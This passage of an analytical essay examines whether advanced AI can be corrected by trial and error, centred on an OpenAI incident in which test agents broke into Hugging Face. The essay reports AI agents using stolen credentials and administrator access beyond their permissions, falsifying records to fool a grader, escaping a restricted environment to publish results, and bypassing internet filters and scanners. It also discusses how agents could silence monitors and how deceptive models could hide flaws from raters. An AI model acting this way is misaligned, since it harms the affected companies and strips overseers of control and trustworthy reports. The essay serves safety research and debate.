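
OpenAI began stopping the agents about eight and a half days after the entry into Hugging Face, and nearly all of that time passed before an alert arrived. This was 54 days after the first forbidden internet access on 26 May, and most of the 54-day delay came after people had seen something wrong.

| Period | Length | What people at OpenAI had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | Use of the message board and forbidden internet access |
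| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Network scanning, traced to the test |
| 5 July to 19 July | 14 days | Unauthorised administrator access to the package server |
| 19 July, alert to first stops | 5.6 hours | Unusual use of credentials |

The second count better measures what went wrong. An earlier alert would have shortened the wait in July, but the problem in May was that the people who had seen the signs and the people who could act on them understood the situation differently. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

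The agents gained further access even in the 5.6 hours between the alert and the first stops. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines running the package server, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. A halt within an hour of the alert would have come before all three steps.

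OpenAI took longer to stop all the related work. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and on 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. But six days later it found and stopped another version. It later paused some training as well.

Under OpenAI's new rules, responders who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. The new rule will probably cause more unnecessary interruptions, but halting a test does much less harm than an intrusion.

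OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It claims the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face on 11 July. That would have left time to prevent the breach, though perhaps not the break-in at Modal two days earlier. But OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what had happened, so success on the records of this incident doesn't show how well the system would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

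### The Medicare portal

A second case from the same summer, involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had a longer delay. The portal was accessed on 18 June, the access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September.

At least 44 days therefore passed before the discovery and 84 before the notice. The notice came 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on the discovery's date in August, and a reporting deadline could have shortened only this delay. Unless the government's own staff had noticed the access, they had no reason to check the portal or change its credentials until the notice came 12 weeks later.

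These dates don't show whether the error grew in the meantime. A single visit to a portal may do no further harm, but stolen credentials, as long as they remain valid, can give access to other systems.

### What would have made the correction fail

The damage at Hugging Face was limited. Agents copied four private code repositories, some private data and many credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face could take back control of its servers, but neither company could undo the copying.

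Any account of how the loop might have failed is inference. The most important difference would have been where the models ran. The agents attacked other companies' computers, but the models directing them stayed on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop them all once it knew. If agents had copied a model to machines outside OpenAI's control, that copy would have kept running after the tests stopped, and OpenAI would have had to find it before shutting it down.

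The intrusion could also have spread from one organisation to the next. On 12 July the agents collected dozens of access keys for other companies' services from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found that the agents had gained only limited access to third parties, including the program at Modal and an account on a storage service. But if they had used each compromised organisation to enter more than one other before it shut them out, the number of intrusions would have compounded. The total would have kept rising until OpenAI stopped the agents, even if every victim had responded as fast as Hugging Face did.

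Tampering with software that many people download would have had a similar effect. On 13 July agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. The proposal was closed without being accepted. If altered code had reached users, rebuilding Hugging Face's servers would not have repaired the users' computers.

Better concealment would have lengthened the delay. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead people. It also reported that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All of these were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

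Agents obtained the monitoring tool's credentials 2 hours and 40 minutes after the tool raised the alarm. If they had obtained the credentials earlier and used them to silence the tool, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators to trace the attack back to its server.

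## Correcting advanced AI by trial and error

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by stopping the tests, working out what had happened, tightening its controls and restarting the work in stages. It wants to make far more capable systems safe in much the same way. Critics doubt this can work, because they expect some failures to go undetected and others to leave nobody able to correct them.

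### What OpenAI proposes

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system", and releasing a system "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The company previously expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2.

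OpenAI itself considers lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed instead of the model itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full round of trial-and-error correction. Some of the company's staff had been using a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a gap in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

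OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

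OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The correction loop had worked where OpenAI was monitoring its models, but those agents were running in a separate set of tests. The company explained a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover all of the other work in which models used tools.

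### A failure with no second attempt

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers can't rely on trial and error to align an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems, but he says they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that capable, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. He doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle, and believes people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

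He argues that a single error would destroy all capacity for correction, so a shorter delay wouldn't help. Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty either. However small the steps are, some system will be the first that could do irreversible harm, and developers will have learned everything they know about alignment from systems that couldn't do such harm.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that this knowledge won't carry over. A more intelligent system has more options, so a problem may first appear when the system is already dangerous, or return after a fix that worked on a weaker system. Deliberate deception is an example, since a system has to be fairly capable to work out how to look aligned. He reckons that if deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of them will appear after it. Developers would have to study those later problems in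 systems that may already be misleading them.

Researchers can try to produce later problems early, under safe conditions. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, but only to the extent that researchers can predict the problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real system.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but argues that people can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on that try with being unable to learn anything before it. Since *AGI Ruin* also allows for learning from weaker systems, they disagree about how many of the lessons will still hold for dangerous ones.

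Experiments on harmless systems can't settle that question, but they provide some evidence. Christiano's position would look weaker if the lessons from each generation of models regularly failed to apply to the next. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is mixed. Tests intended for earlier models missed the new failures, but once the company had seen them, it could build tests that made the model behave better in use.

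### Failures that nobody sees

Iterative correction can also fail without a sudden catastrophe. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people will probably survive if they can see the problems with AI and work on them, so efforts to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where iterative correction fails. This argument about where to direct effort doesn't show that those cases are likely.

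Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on the executive's dashboard. The developers soon stop the program from reporting errors. Customers have as many problems as before, and probably more over time, but the executive no longer hears about them.

He believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has the same effect. People rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This rewards the model for fixing a flaw, but also for any change that keeps the raters from noticing one. The model doesn't need to intend this or even be very capable, because training favours whatever the raters overlook.

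Suppose a model has 100 flaws and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 50 of these and makes the other 30 invisible. The model now has half as many flaws, but raters can't see any of them, and the number of hidden flaws has risen from 20 to 50. The feedback delay for those 50 is endless, as it was at the Buncefield oil depot, where the alarm never sounded.

Companies often create incentives to hide problems. Wentworth argues that humanity survived the resulting hidden failures because people would have found it hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

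Some failures stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and it took decades of large-scale use to reveal the damage it did to people, which a laboratory test would not have shown. Wentworth also imagines asking an AI to design a cheap home fusion generator. The generator works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

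Asking an AI what to look for helps only if people can check the answer. Wentworth compares people who can't to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places, the lord knows too little to tell who is right.

His last argument, taken from Christiano, is about goals that nobody can measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe, but it can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether to vote for her, because Bob may report that he is satisfied whether he was helped or manipulated.

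### Correcting between steps

Control theory also supplies a reply to these critics. Engineers measure a spacecraft's course and correct it on the way, so the launch only has to be roughly right, and they don't need a perfect model of the disturbances. The critics often picture developers who give an AI its values once and then hope the values survive recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. No one could set the values precisely enough for that, but on this reply, developers could correct them along the way.

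If each round of self-improvement means training a new model for weeks or months, developers can also pause after every round, which someone balancing a stick cannot do. They can test the new model, correct it and continue only when they are satisfied.

A simple model shows what such halts achieve. Let x be the amount of misalignment, and suppose that one round of self-improvement multiplies it by m. The developers then stop and remove a share f of it:

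misalignment after the next round = m·(1 − f)·x

If each round multiplies the misalignment by m and the developers remove a fraction f of it, the misalignment shrinks from round to round if f is greater than 1 − 1/m. For example, if each round doubles the misalignment, the developers must remove more than half of it each time to shrink it.

Developers can't correct misalignment they can't detect. If 1 per cent of the original misalignment is undetectable and doubles every round, it will exceed the original total after seven rounds, even if developers remove everything else. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure misalignment this way. Halting solves the problem of speed, but hidden errors still grow with every round.

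### An 11 per cent chance

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds to Wentworth by imagining favourable conditions. Its example is an AI from its author's novel that works like a thousand fast and very intelligent people. Training has made the AI mostly corrigible, with some flaws, where corrigible means that it accepts correction and shutdown. It thinks in readable language, people control how many copies run, and specialists examine its internal workings and set traps for it. The question is whether a very careful team could improve this system step by step until it was fully corrigible.

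The author considers the attempt reckless and likely to fail, but doesn't see why it must. A rough estimate in the essay gives a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in capability is fatal, 50 per cent for deception and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility means. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = about 0.11

With the same figures, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent if the dangers tend to occur together. The estimates are intuitions, which the author offers as thinking out loud. Raising the estimated danger from deception to 75 per cent would halve the result.

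In the comments, Wentworth objected that training selects for what a system produces, not how it thinks. Raters may reward a system for searching its own mind for bad intentions, but pretending to search may be easier, and the raters would have trouble telling the difference.

The author compared this with teaching algebra. A student who passes an algebra test might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but harder questions, essays and closer supervision can make those explanations less likely. Developers could likewise test an AI when it believes nobody is watching, and combine the evidence from many imperfect tests.

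Wentworth rejected this reasoning. In his experience, people who use something easy to measure as a proxy for something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related, so an observation is about as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one. If he is right, more frequent testing would only produce more corrections, many of them harmful.

### When models revise their own answers

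When a language model answers a question and then revises its answer, correction is immediate but unreliable. A wrong answer doesn't get worse before the revision, so neither delay nor error growth can make the process fail. It can still fail if the model changes too many right answers to wrong ones.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), treat the model as both the controller and the process it controls. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a revision, F the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and B the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

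change in accuracy = (1 − p)·F − p·B

The model should therefore revise only if

F / B > p / (1 − p)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, independently derived the same condition and showed how quickly it becomes stricter as accuracy rises. For revision to improve its accuracy, a model that is right 75 per cent of the time must fix wrong answers at a rate (F) more than three times the rate at which it breaks right ones (B). At 95 per cent accuracy, F must be more than 19 times B. If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at F / (F + B), so repeated revision helps a model that starts below this level and harms one that starts above it.

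Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models that anyone can download. Two of the results show how the condition works:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4 per cent | 89.3 per cent |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0 per cent | 35.0 per cent |
| Right answers broken | 19.1 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
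| Share of wrong answers it had to fix to break even | 4.0 per cent | 45.6 per cent |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones it could change, so a correction method that improves an inaccurate system can make an accurate one worse.

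Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models in reading comprehension, 10 of 28 in arithmetic and 9 of 26 in causal reasoning. Zhang also gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to revise their reading answers. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones, much as a delayed correction overshoots when its gain is too high.

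Some newer commercial models still lost accuracy when they revised their answers. In Liu and Meng's tests of mathematics and general reasoning, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. Revision was harmless only for models that changed fewer than 0.5 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut this rate from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Liu and Meng conclude that better instructions can prevent the damage, but that models must fix more errors to make real gains, which probably requires different training.

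When a model corrects its own work, the weak point is knowing which answers to leave alone. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models fail to recognise their own correct answers and end up making them wrong over several rounds. Reitich re-examined an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 arithmetic questions correctly. After it revised unaided, 183 were correct. When the researchers let it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, 195 were correct.

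Outside advice can also do harm when the adviser is less reliable than the system it advises. Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with worked solutions by Mistral, another model. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent, because Mistral alone was right only 34.6 per cent of the time. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose to 85.2 per cent. This test of one pair of small models can't show how well people would oversee an AI more capable than themselves.

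In most of these experiments the model gets no new evidence, which makes trial and error harder than in deployment, where users and monitors supply plenty. In another respect it is easier, because the researchers knew the correct answers and could see when revision did harm. Developers can't check alignment this way, so they could mistake a harmful correction for a success.

### Systems that work around controls

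Unlike a spacecraft, whose position isn't hidden from the people steering it, a misaligned AI might conceal its goals if it predicted that its developers would change it once they knew them. The developers' measurements would then be least reliable when the error was largest. The control-theory reply therefore starts with a system that is already fairly well aligned, which would try to stay that way and help its developers find flaws. Feedback can keep such a system aligned, but it may not correct one that started out badly misaligned.

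The models of 2026 have worked around controls, though mostly without hiding it. When a security scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model, the model found a way past it and said so in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. This openness makes monitoring possible. Wentworth's warning applies here, since training a model not to write such things down could remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

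These models were getting past obstacles to their tasks, which is different from resisting retraining or shutdown. But an interruption is also an obstacle if the model's task would go better without it. People can halt a system only if it stops when they tell it to or runs on machines they can switch off.

### How fast AI is improving AI

Recursive self-improvement would raise the growth rate. If each advance made the next come faster, a correction that always took six months would span more and more doublings.

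In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they are not independent. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of development.

The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

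Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next. Suppose each improvement leads to another r times as large. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to 1 / (1 − r) times the first one. With an r of 0.5, for example, the feedback doubles the original gain and then fades out. If r is 1 or more, each improvement is at least as large as the one before, and the process doesn't fade out by itself.

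Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, which corresponds to an r below 1. That makes a sudden jump seem less likely, but the judgement may soon be out of date because the share of research that Claude leads can rise so much in six months. Progress is also fast without acceleration. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so at that rate it would double about three times before a correction that takes a year is finished.

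### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

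By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

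These pauses show that developers will sometimes stop, even when stopping causes what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". But most of the pauses followed a visible incident. The control-theory reply works only if developers stop after every step, even when nothing seems wrong.

A halt also helps only as much as the repair people make during it. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that the problem had returned in a new form after a repair, while defenders of iterative deployment can answer that OpenAI noticed it and stopped the run.

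In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate worldwide. This would slow the growth of AI capabilities. If they doubled every eight months instead of the current four, they would grow less than threefold during a year-long correction, rather than eightfold.

Competition makes it hard to slow down or halt. A company that is 12 months ahead of its rivals and needs three months to check each new model can make four checks before it loses its lead. Yudkowsky thinks that even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only postpone the danger, because weaker developers will eventually be able to build the same systems unless hardware and software stop improving everywhere. The extra time could still be valuable if researchers used it to find better ways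 to detect misalignment.

Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Evaluators could shorten the delay between the first signs of trouble and a decision to act. For example, an evaluator with access to several teams at OpenAI might have passed on the warning signs that one team saw in May. But evaluators can't shorten the delay for a failure that no available test reveals.

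OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to shorten the delay too. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause should come within an hour. The hour starts when the monitoring picks up the activity, so it doesn't include any time before the activity looks suspicious. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

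It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The capacity to correct AI systems would then grow along with those systems, which couldn't happen with a fixed number of human staff. But a model that checks another model may miss the same problems, particularly if the same company trained both in similar ways. Like Wentworth's medieval lord, people would then be relying on an adviser whose warnings they can't check.
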